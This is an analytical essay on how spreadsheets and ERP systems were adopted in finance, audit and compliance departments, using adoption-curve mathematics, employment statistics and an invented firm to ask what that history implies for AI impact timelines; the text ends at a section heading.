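# What the Adoption of Office Technology in Finance, Audit and Compliance Implies for AI Impact Timelines

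## Back-office work and the dates that an adoption lag connects

An organisation's back office consists of the departments that keep its records, run its controls and write its reports, chiefly finance, audit and compliance. Finance staff record what the organisation earns, spends and owes. Internal auditors test whether the controls over those records work, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on the published accounts. Compliance staff check that the organisation obeys the laws that govern its business, such as those on money laundering and data retention. In the United States about three million people do this work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* gives about 1.58 million jobs for accountants and auditors in 2024, and the Bureau puts bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at about 1.5 million in 2025.

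These departments adopted spreadsheets first, then enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which run a firm's accounts, purchasing, stock and payroll on shared data. Next came robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to operate other programs through their screens. The newest is generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or analysis on request, including agents that carry out several steps alone. Forecasters of AI's economic effects often treat the earlier technologies as evidence about the newest. They usually measure the adoption lag, the time from a technology's availability to its adoption by a stated share of users. How useful a lag is for forecasting depends on the users' work and on what the surveyors counted as adoption.

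### One month's accounts, from invoice to signature

Marlow Pumps is an invented manufacturer whose shares trade on a US stock exchange. On 28 March a contractor repairs one of its machines for $48,000, and the invoice arrives on 4 April. The cost belongs to March because the contractor did the work then, so an accountant has to record an estimate of it, called an accrual, before the invoice comes.

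The accrual is one step in the monthly close, the process of finalising a month's accounts. SAP Press' *A look at a typical closing calendar* lays the process out over five days. On day 1 staff pay suppliers, close the ledger of what the firm owes them, and match customers' payments to invoices. On day 2 they book accruals and depreciation, and reconcile the firm's cash records with the bank's. On day 3 they deal with shared costs and transactions between subsidiaries, and review the balance sheet and the profit and loss account. On day 4 they finalise both statements and consolidate the group's figures. On day 5 head office reviews the result, closes the period and reports to regulators. A large global firm may need more than 300 steps, and many firms need longer than five days. A study by Xie and Choi, described by MIT Sloan, found that some firms finished about two weeks after month-end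 and others more than a week later.

Suppose that on day 2 a Marlow clerk types $4,800 for the repair instead of $48,000. Auditing clerks, who check postings and documents for such errors, might catch it. They may correct small errors themselves but normally pass major discrepancies to senior staff. On day 3 a reviewer compares March's maintenance cost with February's and the previous March's, and finds it oddly low. The Journal of Accountancy, a magazine for the US profession, advises reviewers to make these comparisons, document every large anomaly, and have a supervisor look at the exceptions before anyone issues the report. The reviewer also has to judge whether the error is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The magazine recommends the same test when staff choose how precisely to estimate an accrual. A gap of $43,200 is probably immaterial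 at a firm of Marlow's size, but the same error at a hundred sites could be material.

Outside auditors then look at how the books reached their final state. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies, and its *Audit Focus* on journal entries lists common signs of a fraudulent entry, including a seldom-used account, an author who does not normally make entries, and a posting at the end of the period with little or no explanation. If Marlow's finance director fixes the accrual personally on day 4 and leaves the description blank, the entry will show two of those signs even though the correction is honest. Auditors also have to know how entries are made. A footnote to the auditing standards in force from 2002 to 2010, the PCAOB's *AU316 fn23*, required them to understand the automated and manual procedures used to prepare financial statements,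 including those for recording journal entries and adjustments. When software takes over a manual step, auditors therefore have a new procedure to understand.

The clerk's mistake takes time to fix inside the firm, and it can matter legally once the figures leave. Marlow's March accounts go into the quarterly report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Section 1350 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to attach a written statement to each such report certifying that it complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. An officer who certifies the report without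 knowing about the clerk's mistake commits no crime under this section.

Honest errors also have legal consequences. As the PCAOB summarised the law in 2004, section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a public company to assess, at each fiscal year-end, whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. If three people miss a wrong accrual, the error is evidence about those controls even after someone corrects it. So the close produces both the accounts and a record of who checked them, and Marlow has to keep producing that record whatever tool drafts the entries.

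### Four dates

Suppose Marlow's staff start using an AI assistant to draft accruals and explain variances. Four dates then matter, and forecasters often run them together.

- The capability date is when a technology can do a task to the required standard.
- Adoption is the first real use of the technology by a person or an organisation, however small.
- Scaled use is routine use across most of the work the technology suits.
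- Impact is a measurable change in output, cost, time or employment.

Marlow employs 200 people in finance, audit and compliance, who together work 8,000 hours a week and cost $20 million a year. A surveyor asks each of them, "Have you used generative AI at work in the past month?" and 180 say yes, so adoption is 90%.

Those 180 people use the assistant for an average of an hour and a half a week, or 270 hours in all. If the assistant suits 40% of the departments' work, it could be in use for 3,200 hours, so current use is about 8% of the potential. If each hour with the assistant saves twenty minutes, the departments save 90 hours a week. That is about 1.1% of working time, spread across 180 people at half an hour each, and no jobs are cut. The close takes as long as before, because the accountants still wait for the bank's records on day 2 and the supervisors still review the exceptions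 one by one. Licences at $30 a month per user cost $64,800 a year, which raises the departments' costs by about 0.3%. All 180 people answered the survey truthfully, but Marlow's accounts show no gain from the assistant.

Real surveys show a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, the source of Marlow's figure. Yet 89% of them reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. Over the following three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. The survey measured productivity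 as sales per employee, so ordinary changes in sales would hide a saving the size of Marlow's.

The wording of a survey question can change the measured adoption rate as much as the technology does. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) criticises researchers for using "adopting", "using" and "implementing" AI interchangeably. He cites a US survey in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function. Estimates differ more than tenfold across the studies that Yotzov and colleagues review. For 2025, McKinsey reported that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one function, while the US Census Bureau's business survey gave a figure of 18% in December.

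Adoption figures also depend on whether they count workers' own use or formal adoption by their organisations. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the USA, South Africa and the EU for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). In the EU, 65% said they used AI, but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted it. The share of work hours spent using AI is smaller still. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

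The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws a similar distinction between the invention of AI methods, innovation in products, adoption by individual users and diffusion through society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked: the capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But their deployment stage does not separate first use from routine use, and Marlow is between the two. Researchers on office software have measures for this interval. The implementation lag runs from an organisation's purchase of a technology to its first benefits,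 and the assimilation gap is the difference between the share of organisations that have acquired a technology and the share that have put it to scaled use.

### The logistic curve

To compare lags, analysts usually fit a curve to the share of users over time. Jeyaraj and Sabherwal (2014), in *The Bass Model of Diffusion*, describe the typical pattern: a few people take up a new technology early, most follow in the middle and some come late, so the running total traces an S. Brancheau and Wetherbe (1990), in *The Adoption of Spreadsheet Software*, found that shape among more than 500 professionals in the finance and accounting departments of 18 large businesses, which is some reason to use it for the back office. The simplest formula for the S is the logistic curve:

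share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date in years, share(t) is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted by that date, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter m is the midpoint, the date when the share is one half, because the exponent is then zero and exp(0) is 1. The parameter k sets the steepness. The formula follows from a simple contagion model, in which the chance that a remaining non-user adopts is k times the share of people who already have.

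It is easier to see what k does through the odds, meaning adopters divided by non-adopters. Rearranging the formula gives

share / (1 − share) = exp(k(t − m))

so the odds grow by a factor of exp(k) every year. If k is 0.69, they double annually.

The time from 10% to 90% follows in a few lines. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides:

k(t₁₀ − m) = −ln 9, so t₁₀ = m − (ln 9)/k

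k(t₉₀ − m) = ln 9, so t₉₀ = m + (ln 9)/k

t₉₀ − t₁₀ = 2(ln 9)/k = (ln 81)/k ≈ 4.4/k

*Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the general form for any pair of shares p₁ and p₂: (1/k) × ln[p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))].

Suppose 20% of finance departments had adopted some tool by January 2024 and 50% by January 2026. The odds rose fourfold in two years, from 0.25 to 1, so k is (ln 4)/2, or 0.69, and m is January 2026. The curve takes 4.4/0.69, or about 6.3 years, to go from 10% to 90%. It passed 10% around the end of October 2022 and will reach 90% in about March 2029.

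If the same surveyors had asked about scaled use and found 5% and then 10%, the odds would have risen from 0.053 to 0.111, k would be 0.37, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take 11.8 years, ending in late 2037. The two forecasts differ by more than eight years, even though the departments and the tool are the same.

Calculating an adoption lag also requires the technology's release date, which the formula doesn't include. The lag to half of users is m minus that date. A delay can change either m or k. A rule that stops every department from adopting the technology for two years raises m and delays every milestone by two years. If each department instead has to work through its own slow approval process, k may fall, which would stretch the curve.

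According to Jeyaraj and Sabherwal, models of this kind assume that the population is fixed in size, each member makes a single yes-or-no decision, no one gives up the technology, and its value to users stays the same. The last assumption fits spreadsheet programs better than generative AI, because the AI assistant a department rejected in 2023 is different from the one available in 2026. The logistic curve is also symmetric, so its second half takes as long as its first. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion (2017)* describes a common alternative, the Gompertz curve, which grows fastest at an earlier stage and so has a longer tail of late adopters. Early data seldom show which of the two curves fits.

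### The argument from slow back offices

An impact timeline is a forecast of when AI will change output, jobs or growth by a stated amount. The argument that evidence from back-office work should lengthen these forecasts has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Finance, audit and compliance departments adopted earlier office technology slowly.
2. The causes of that delay persist.
3. Advanced AI is comparable to the earlier technology.
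4. Delay in these departments holds back the wider economy.
5. Impact timelines should therefore lengthen by a definite amount.

The claim that new technologies spread slowly usually rests on larger examples than office technology. According to *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, new technologies mostly spread more slowly than the most sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though AI should spread faster than that. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which relies on the same history, electricity spread slowly because factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

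Premise 2 concerns institutional friction, the delay caused by rules, liability, controls and professional standards rather than technical shortcomings. Marlow's certifying officers and its record of checks are examples. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing (2026)* predicts that, because of such friction, documents written with AI will take seven years or more to become the norm in law, healthcare, finance and regulatory affairs, and may never do so. It bases this on an analogy with earlier technological revolutions, not on a measured rate of change. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle (2026)* uses a formal model in which compliance risk raises the effective cost of AI. It predicts that finance and other heavily regulated industries will keep mixed teams of people and AI for longer, but that replacement within them will begin in back-office analytics and documentation, and that a regulator's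 approval of a system can set off a sudden jump in adoption.

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among forecasters to premise 3. Those who expect slow diffusion argue that approval, liability and reorganisation take time however capable the system is. Those who expect rapid diffusion respond that a sufficiently capable system could, unlike a spreadsheet, adapt itself to an organisation and solve its own deployment problems.

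Slow adoption in these departments would hold back the whole economy only if their work were a bottleneck, a slow task that limits total output because faster tasks cannot replace it. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement (2026)* summarises a general argument of this kind from the trading firm Citadel Securities. According to this argument, AI may improve itself at a compounding rate, but institutions do not adopt it at a compounding rate, and the bottlenecks inside them rule out both a growth explosion and a rapid displacement of workers. For the argument to apply to Marlow, the firm would have to be unable to make or sell more pumps until its accounts department speeds up.

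The five premises would change the expected date when the close gets cheaper or the departments get smaller. They wouldn't change the capability date, so someone can accept all five and still expect an AI system to be able to run Marlow's close next year.

Forecasters also need to estimate how long the delay will be, and the writers who expect one disagree widely. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that transformative effects will take decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* cites three to five additional years for healthcare AI systems that already match human diagnosticians in research settings, and one to four years from release for the widespread adoption of coding assistants. A forecaster who adds three years to an impact timeline would give a government or an employer very different advice from one who adds thirty.

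## Fast adoption by individual workers in the case of the spreadsheet

The electronic spreadsheet fits poorly with the argument's first premise, that finance, audit and compliance departments adopted earlier office technology slowly. Accountants bought the first spreadsheet program as soon as it went on sale, and most of those who would ever use a spreadsheet had probably started within about a decade. The number of bookkeepers changed much more slowly, and spreadsheets were only one cause of the change.

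### The task that spreadsheets removed

A spreadsheet was originally a large sheet of paper, or several taped together, on which an accountant set out a firm's costs and revenues in rows and columns. The Planet Money podcast's *Episode 606* (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2017) describes calculations that took days and small adjustments that took another day of erasing and refilling boxes. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* explains that the results of several spreadsheets went into a larger master sheet, so staff had to follow any change through the whole chain with a pencil, a rubber and a calculator.

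Suppose Marlow Pumps drew up a budget in 1975 with a column for each month, a column for the year, and rows for sales, wages, materials, total cost and profit. A wage rise from April changes wages, total cost and profit in nine monthly columns and the annual one, which makes 30 cells. If ten departments keep such a sheet and a master sheet adds them up, the accountant has to rework 330 cells by hand. At a minute each, that takes five and a half hours. In an electronic spreadsheet, the accountant types the new wages and the computer uses formulas to work out the rest.

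Computers could produce spreadsheets long before most accountants had access to a computer. Power (2000), in *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets*, traces the idea to Richard Mattessich, a Berkeley professor whose 1964 book included budgets that a mainframe program had laid out as spreadsheets. The mainframe programs of the 1960s and 1970s were slow and difficult to use. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had to prepare a case study either by hand or with a program on a time-shared mainframe. He wrote his own program for the Apple II personal computer instead. The prototype handled five columns and twenty rows. Bob Frankston, an acquaintance from MIT, made it faster and larger, and it went on sale as VisiCalc on 17 October 1979.

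The adoption lag depends heavily on the starting date. It is fifteen years longer if counted from Mattessich's book than from VisiCalc, and most of those extra years were spent waiting for cheap computers.

Power puts VisiCalc's sales at about 30,000 copies a month by 1981 and about 500,000 over its lifetime, so the 1981 rate can't have lasted much more than a year. About 3.1 million Americans worked as accountants, auditors or bookkeeping clerks in 1983, or about six for every copy of VisiCalc ever sold. Unless they shared copies widely, most of them must have started with a later program.

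For many, that program was Lotus 1-2-3, which came out in January 1983 and added charts and database functions. Its maker had revenue of $53 million that year and $156 million the next. In 1985 it bought the company behind VisiCalc and discontinued VisiCalc. Microsoft launched Excel for the Apple Macintosh that year and for Windows in 1987, and Excel led the market for most of the 1990s. Users therefore changed their spreadsheet program twice in little more than a decade.

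All three programs removed the need to recalculate by hand, but someone still had to type in the invoices, decide what to accrue, review the result and sign it.

### Who adopted, and from whom they learned

The closest study of how spreadsheets spread through finance departments is by Brancheau and Wetherbe, whose S-shaped curve came up earlier. They combined a field study with a historical analysis of 24 business units in manufacturing and service firms, and covered only finance and accounting so that differences between types of department wouldn't distort the results. They were testing innovation diffusion theory, which describes how new practices spread through a population, on software that office workers ran themselves.

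Much of the theory held up. Early adopters were younger and better educated than late adopters. They paid more attention to mass media, talked more with other people, and were more likely to be the colleagues whose opinions others sought.

Two predictions failed. Brancheau and Wetherbe found that personal contact dominated at every stage, whereas the theory predicts that mass media matter more when people first hear of an innovation and personal contact matters more when they make up their minds. They had also expected the firms' information systems departments to be the theory's "change agent", whose job is to promote the innovation. Those departments played only a minor part because the users were leading the process themselves.

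The study also implies that the midpoint of adoption among these professionals came less than eleven years after VisiCalc went on sale, and probably several years less, since the fieldwork came before publication in 1990. A running total of adopters looks like an S only after growth has begun to slow, which happens at the midpoint of a logistic curve. This estimate covers only large firms. It also measures adoption rather than how much people used spreadsheets, so a person who used Lotus 1-2-3 for one budget a year may count the same as one who used it every day.

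### Why a cautious department moved quickly

VisiCalc was cheap. Goldstein, in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, gives its price as $99, and by 1982 the list price was still only $250. The computer it ran on cost a good deal more, but VisiCalc was useful enough that people bought computers to run it.

One person could also decide to buy it. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, saw the prototype in his local computer store and became VisiCalc's first registered owner. A single change to a paper spreadsheet used to take him up to a day. The program did it in seconds, so he needed no business case to see the benefit. Frankston told AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, that he and Bricklin had modest expectations until they let finance people try the program, but that computer programmers were "underwhelmed".

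The most important reason is probably that the spreadsheet didn't change how the official books were kept. In 1984 an accountant at Marlow could have worked out the March accruals in Lotus 1-2-3 and given the total to the clerk who had always posted it. The supervisor would have reviewed the same ledger entry as before, and the auditors would have tested it the same way, so the accountant would have needed no new approvals. Similarly, someone at Marlow today can ask an AI assistant to explain a variance without changing the close.

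This explanation is an inference from how the software was sold and used. Brancheau and Wetherbe studied adopters and their sources of information only in finance and accounting, so their results can't show how much price or the lack of approvals contributed, or whether finance was quicker than marketing. Fichman's (1992) review of eighteen empirical studies from 1981 to 1991, *Information Technology Diffusion*, offers some indirect support. He found that researchers were most likely to get conclusive results in settings like those where classical diffusion theory was developed, such as individuals adopting technology for personal use. His framework treats adoption by organisations as a separate case with its own variables. The spreadsheet's adoption lag is therefore a reasonable guide for tools that an accountant can pick up alone, but not for systems that a firm has to install for everyone.

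The lack of approvals allowed costly errors. JP Morgan lost about $6 billion on trades, partly because a spreadsheet divided a risk indicator by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, according to the BBC. The error made the risks look half as large as they were.

### Clerks and accountants since 1983

If spreadsheets cut the labour in bookkeeping, the effect should appear in employment. The best-known figures come from Planet Money. According to Tim Harford's summary of them, quoted in Naughton's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, the United States lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch and gained 600,000 for other kinds of accountant.

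Official statistics broadly support the direction of both changes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2000) gives results for 1983 and 1999 from the monthly household survey run by the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). For 2025, the BLS table *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives the labour force and the number of unemployed people in each occupation. Subtracting the unemployed from the labour force gives the number in work.

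| People in work, United States | 1983 | 1999 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970,000 | 1,691,000 | 1,254,000 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105,000 | 1,658,000 | 1,766,000 |
| All occupations | 100.8 million | 133.5 million | 163.5 million |
| Clerks as a share of all workers | 1.95% | 1.27% | 0.77% |
| Accountants as a share of all workers | 1.10% | 1.24% | 1.08% |

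Between 1983 and 2025 the number of clerks fell by about 716,000 and the number of accountants rose by about 661,000. The gain for accountants is close to Planet Money's figure, but the loss for clerks is much larger. The ten extra years don't seem to explain the difference, because the number of full-time clerks rose from 830,000 in 2014 to 890,000 in 2025 in a separate Bureau series, FRED's *Employed full time*. Planet Money may have used a different series or grouped the jobs differently.

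Accountants made up a slightly smaller share of the workforce in 2025 than in 1983. If their share had stayed the same, workforce growth alone would have added about 687,000 accountant jobs, slightly more than the 661,000 that were added. At their 1983 share, clerks would have numbered about 3.2 million in 2025, but there were 1.25 million. The popular account, in which spreadsheets destroyed dull jobs and created a larger number of interesting ones, relies on comparing raw job counts across four decades in which total employment grew by 62%.

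It is also hard to say how much of either change spreadsheets caused. The number of clerks fell by about 1% a year between 1983 and 1999, when spreadsheets were spreading, and slightly faster between 1999 and 2025, when nearly every office already had them, so other software must account for much of the later fall. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, these workers post transactions, assign costs and income to accounts, handle cash and cheques, and reconcile records. A spreadsheet speeds up the arithmetic, while bookkeeping software can take over much of the posting. The Bureau attributes the decline in clerks' jobs to software in general.

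Some of the clerks' work also moved to people with other job titles. The number of data entry keyers rose from 311,000 in 1983 to 746,000 in 1999, a larger change than the fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks, although many keyers will have had nothing to do with accounts. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, gives the example of the "billing, posting and calculating machine operator", a job that appeared in the statistics for about a decade. In his view, a worker could have gone from stock clerk to machine operator and back to stock clerk while serving the same purpose for the business.

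Evans gives other reasons not to credit the growth in accountants to any one technology. The spreadsheet was one of many technologies that automated accounting over a century, including calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes and ERP systems. New regulation also led to a surge in hiring of certified public accountants (CPAs), who are licensed in the US. Faster analysis raised demand for analysis too. If valuing a company from its expected future cash flows takes thirty seconds instead of a week, people will value many more companies. Sneider's clients similarly began asking him what would happen if they hired more staff or cut a price. Spreadsheets most plausibly added accountants through this extra demand, but the employment figures don't separate its effect from those of regulation or a growing economy.

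The counts are also uncertain. The household survey found 1,658,000 accountants and auditors in 1999. A year later, the employer survey in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* found 863,320. The employer survey leaves out people who work for themselves, but half the profession is unlikely to be self-employed, so the surveys must also classify people differently. Single years can mislead as well. In the FRED series, the number of full-time clerks fell by 91,000 in 2024 and rose by 112,000 in 2025. Detecting a new tool's effect on these occupations therefore requires a long series, and an effect of a few per cent could not be detected for years.

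The number of employed accountants and auditors fell sharply before generative AI could have had much effect. Fortune (2022) cites a Bloomberg Tax analysis that found a 17% drop between a peak in 2019 and 2021. Employers were still trying to hire, and professors saw enrolment in graduate accounting programmes decline. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that the number of people taking the CPA exam had fallen to its lowest since 2006, and raises the possibility that time-saving software contributed to the shortage. Employment totals alone don't show whether a fall began with too few recruits or with automation, so a forecaster who measured AI's effect from the 2019 peak would attribute earlier losses to AI.

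### Reluctance to leave Excel

Accountants adopted the spreadsheet quickly, and it has proved hard to replace. In 2017 a column in The Wall Street Journal suggested that finance departments replace Excel with more advanced programs. One reader replied that he would give it up "after you ripped it from my cold, dead hands."

Riley, Church and Schmidt (2020), in *Will We Ever Give Up Our Beloved Excel?*, investigated why. In 2018 they surveyed 92 practising accountants at a professional conference and a state CPA meeting, asking them to rate statements about moving from Excel to a newer data analysis tool on a scale from 1 to 7. The respondents mostly accepted that the new tool would help, giving an average of 4.6 to the statement that it would let them work more quickly. They rated the drawbacks of switching slightly higher, with averages of 5.0 for both the effort they had already put into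 mastering their current way of working and the risk of unexpected hassles. Accountants who saw greater drawbacks were more resistant to switching, but they didn't think the new tool was less valuable. The researchers conclude that managers should make the switch easier and spend less effort arguing for it.

The resistance was milder than the letters to the newspaper suggest. The average ratings were 2.8 for "I will not comply with the change" and 3.2 for opposing it, both on the cooperative side of the scale. However, people who go to professional conferences may be more open to new tools than their colleagues. Answers about a hypothetical switch are also weak evidence of what people will do in the last week of a quarter.

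Accountants' behaviour in the same period suggests that the habit was strong. A 2017 survey of 350 finance chiefs and senior finance staff at financial institutions, reported by Banking Exchange, found that the industry still relied heavily on spreadsheets despite having many specialised programs to choose from. The company behind the survey sells one of those programs, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, but it had no such reason to say that spreadsheets "aren't going anywhere".

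The way spreadsheets spread helps explain why accountants kept using them. Accountants learned from colleagues and built up files that those colleagues could open, so one who stops using Excel loses the format they all share, and switching together requires a decision by the whole department. Moving from VisiCalc to Lotus 1-2-3 and then to Excel was easier because the rows, columns and formulas stayed much the same. Accountants who switch to an analytics program have to give these up, nearly forty years after VisiCalc put them on a screen.

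## Years from purchase to benefit in enterprise resource planning

Installing an ERP system takes wider agreement than replacing Excel, because purchasing, stock, payroll and accounts must all change how they work at the same time. In the 1990s the average large firm spent about two and a half years on an installation before it saw a benefit. This delay is some of the strongest evidence for the premise that back offices adopt technology slowly. Yet by 1998 most of the largest American companies had an ERP system or were installing one.

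### What an ERP system replaces

Before ERP, large firms had software for most of these functions, but usually a separate program for each. Suppose Marlow Pumps still keeps repair jobs in one program, purchase orders in a second and the ledger in a third. When the contractor repairs the machine on 28 March, the $48,000 reaches the March accounts only if a clerk hears about the job, estimates its cost and types in an accrual.

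An ERP system puts all three on one database. Purchasing enters an order for $48,000 before the contractor arrives. On 28 March the maintenance supervisor records that the work is finished, and the system posts the accrual using the figure in the order, so nobody has to retype it. When the invoice arrives on 4 April, the system compares it with the order and flags any difference. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) describes a similar chain in sales, where one order can change production plans, stock levels and staff schedules and generate the customer's invoice.

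The accounts department saves the clerk's work only if people outside it change their habits. The supervisor has to record jobs on the day they finish, which doesn't help him repair machines. Site managers have to stop phoning contractors first and sending the paperwork later. Finance and maintenance have to agree on one list of cost codes. If any of them doesn't, the clerk goes back to estimating. Errors also spread further. If someone types $4,800 into the order by mistake, it goes straight into the accrual and the cash forecast, and nobody has a chance to notice while retyping it.

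The software also comes with a standard version of each process, so a firm has to either pay programmers to change the software or change its own routines. Allied Waste, an American refuse company, abandoned its project with SAP, the German company that sells the most widely used ERP package. Allied Waste's chief executive complained that SAP expected customers to "change your business to go with the way the software works".

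### Thirty-one months and $15 million

Hitt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which installation took one to three years, averaging 21 months, and benefits began after an average of 31 months. Both periods seem to run from the start of the project, so the average firm used its new system for about ten months before it benefited. The implementation lag starts at purchase, so it is longer still if the firm waits before starting the project.

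A typical installation cost about $15 million, and some firms spent 2% or 3% of a year's revenue. Software licences took about 16% of the budget, or $2.4 million. Hardware took 14%, and training and other internal staff costs took 10%. The remaining 60%, about $9 million, paid for setting up, installing and customising the system, and most of it went to outside consultants. Free software would therefore have saved Marlow $2.4 million but little time. If AI shortens the lag between purchase and benefit, it will have to do so mainly by speeding up the consultants' work.

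These averages describe large firms, and smaller ones paid much less. The averages come from a textbook and a survey in which 101 American firms reported on their own performance, so the 31 months probably marks when managers noticed a benefit. Such averages also tend to leave out projects that never produced a benefit. FoxMeyer, a drug company with $7 billion in revenue, planned to spend $65 million on SAP's system. It went bankrupt and claimed in court that the project was one of the reasons. The chocolate maker Hershey fell three months behind schedule, and its managers said the delay was one reason earnings would miss expectations by 10%. A member of Hershey's project team said the company recovered the benefits in the long run.

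### Performance before and after the system went live

Managers' reports are weak evidence of benefits, so Hitt and colleagues also looked at company accounts. They obtained SAP's American sales records for 1986 to 1998, which showed the firms that had bought the system, the parts they used and when each installation finished. They matched about 350 buyers to the published accounts of listed companies. They then compared buyers with other firms, and compared each buyer's results before, during and after installation.

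Firms that bought ERP produced between 1.7% and 4.2% more than other firms with the same capital and labour, depending on the method. Good firms may be more likely to buy ERP, so comparing performance before, during and after installation is more informative. Performance rose by 3.6% during installation and then fell by 4.7% on completion, which left firms 1.1% below where they started. The researchers had expected it to fall during installation and stay low for a while afterwards. None of the measured changes is statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the fall on completion is significant in a smaller group of large firms for which the researchers also had data on computers.

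Hitt and colleagues suggest that firms began using parts of the system before they declared the project complete, or gained early from related changes such as dealing with fewer suppliers. If so, the first benefits came in less than 31 months. But sales per employee rose by about a quarter during installation, which is hard to attribute to partly installed software. The firms that could afford the project may have been those already growing fast, and the researchers say reverse causality remains a significant concern. They also had few observations after completion, so they could detect the slowdown but not a recovery.

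Investors seem to have expected a recovery. The stock market valued buyers about 13% more highly than other firms with similar assets in the same industry. Among the large firms, the gap shrank to under 3% after adjusting for how many computers each one owned. Among buyers alone, market value was 6.3% higher during installation than before it, and 7.9% higher afterwards. These figures are adjusted for the general rise in share prices in the 1990s, but not for any special enthusiasm for companies that were buying software.

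*The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning Systems on Firm Performance* (Poston and Grabski, 2000) compared 50 firms that had announced ERP projects with similar firms that had none, and also found a slowdown. In the year after installation, the adopters' production costs rose from 59.0% to 60.6% of revenue and their overheads from 24.8% to 26.1%, although both increases are only marginally significant. The adopters employed about 3% fewer people per dollar of revenue, but the comparison firms cut staff by more. Among the 26 adopters with three years of data, the rise in overheads had disappeared by the third year.

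Finance departments gained less from ERP than its purpose would suggest. Poston and Grabski cite a 1998 survey of 62 Fortune 500 companies in which 19% listed a faster financial close as a benefit of ERP and 27% listed fewer staff.

Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tested for reverse causality using a vendor's sales records for 623 listed American firms from 1998 to 2005. The records gave separate dates for buying the system and for going live, when staff start using it for real work. If firms buy ERP because they are doing well, performance should already be higher at purchase. If the system improves performance, the gain should appear only once it is live.

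Buying an ERP system had no measurable link with performance, but going live with one did. Firms with a live system had about 7% higher sales per employee and turned over their stock about 15% faster, but showed no gain in profit margins or return on assets. Aral and colleagues conclude that using ERP causes better performance, but their evidence for this is limited. The estimated difference in sales per employee at purchase is 0.9%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about −8% to +10%, which includes the 7% found after going live. Some buyers also never finish installing the system, so the firms that do go live may be the better managed ones.

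The gain from ERP also depended on what firms bought next. When Aral and colleagues added software for managing suppliers and customers to their analysis, the link between ERP and sales per employee went from positive to slightly negative, while the link for supplier software was large and positive. They think this is most likely because firms that succeeded with ERP went on to buy the other systems. If so, some of the benefit arrived with a second round of purchases, years after the first.

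### One firm's calendar

Aral and colleagues interviewed managers at Scientific-Atlanta, which supplied equipment for broadband networks, and recorded each step of its ERP project.

| Step | Date | Months from purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A new chief executive arrives and management decides to buy | 1992 | 24 to 35 before |
| The firm buys SAP's system | December 1994 | 0 |
| Installation starts | July 1995 | 7 after |
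| The first phase goes live | April 1996 | 16 after |
| The full system goes live | January 1997 | 25 after |

Scientific-Atlanta's installation took 18 months, close to the average of 1.46 years that Poston and Grabski found. The system was fully live just over two years after purchase and four to five years after the decision. At least two of those years passed before the firm bought anything. The interviews give no date for the first benefits. If they came ten months after the system went live, as in the average project, they arrived around November 1997, 35 months after purchase and five to six years after the decision. The firm added supplier and customer systems between 2003 and 2005.

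A forecaster could therefore get a lag of 18 months or nearly six years from the same project. The shorter figure suits a firm that has already signed a contract, while the longer one is a better guide for a technology that boards have only begun to discuss. However, one firm's experience can't show how typical the two-year wait was.

### The spread across large firms and the year 2000

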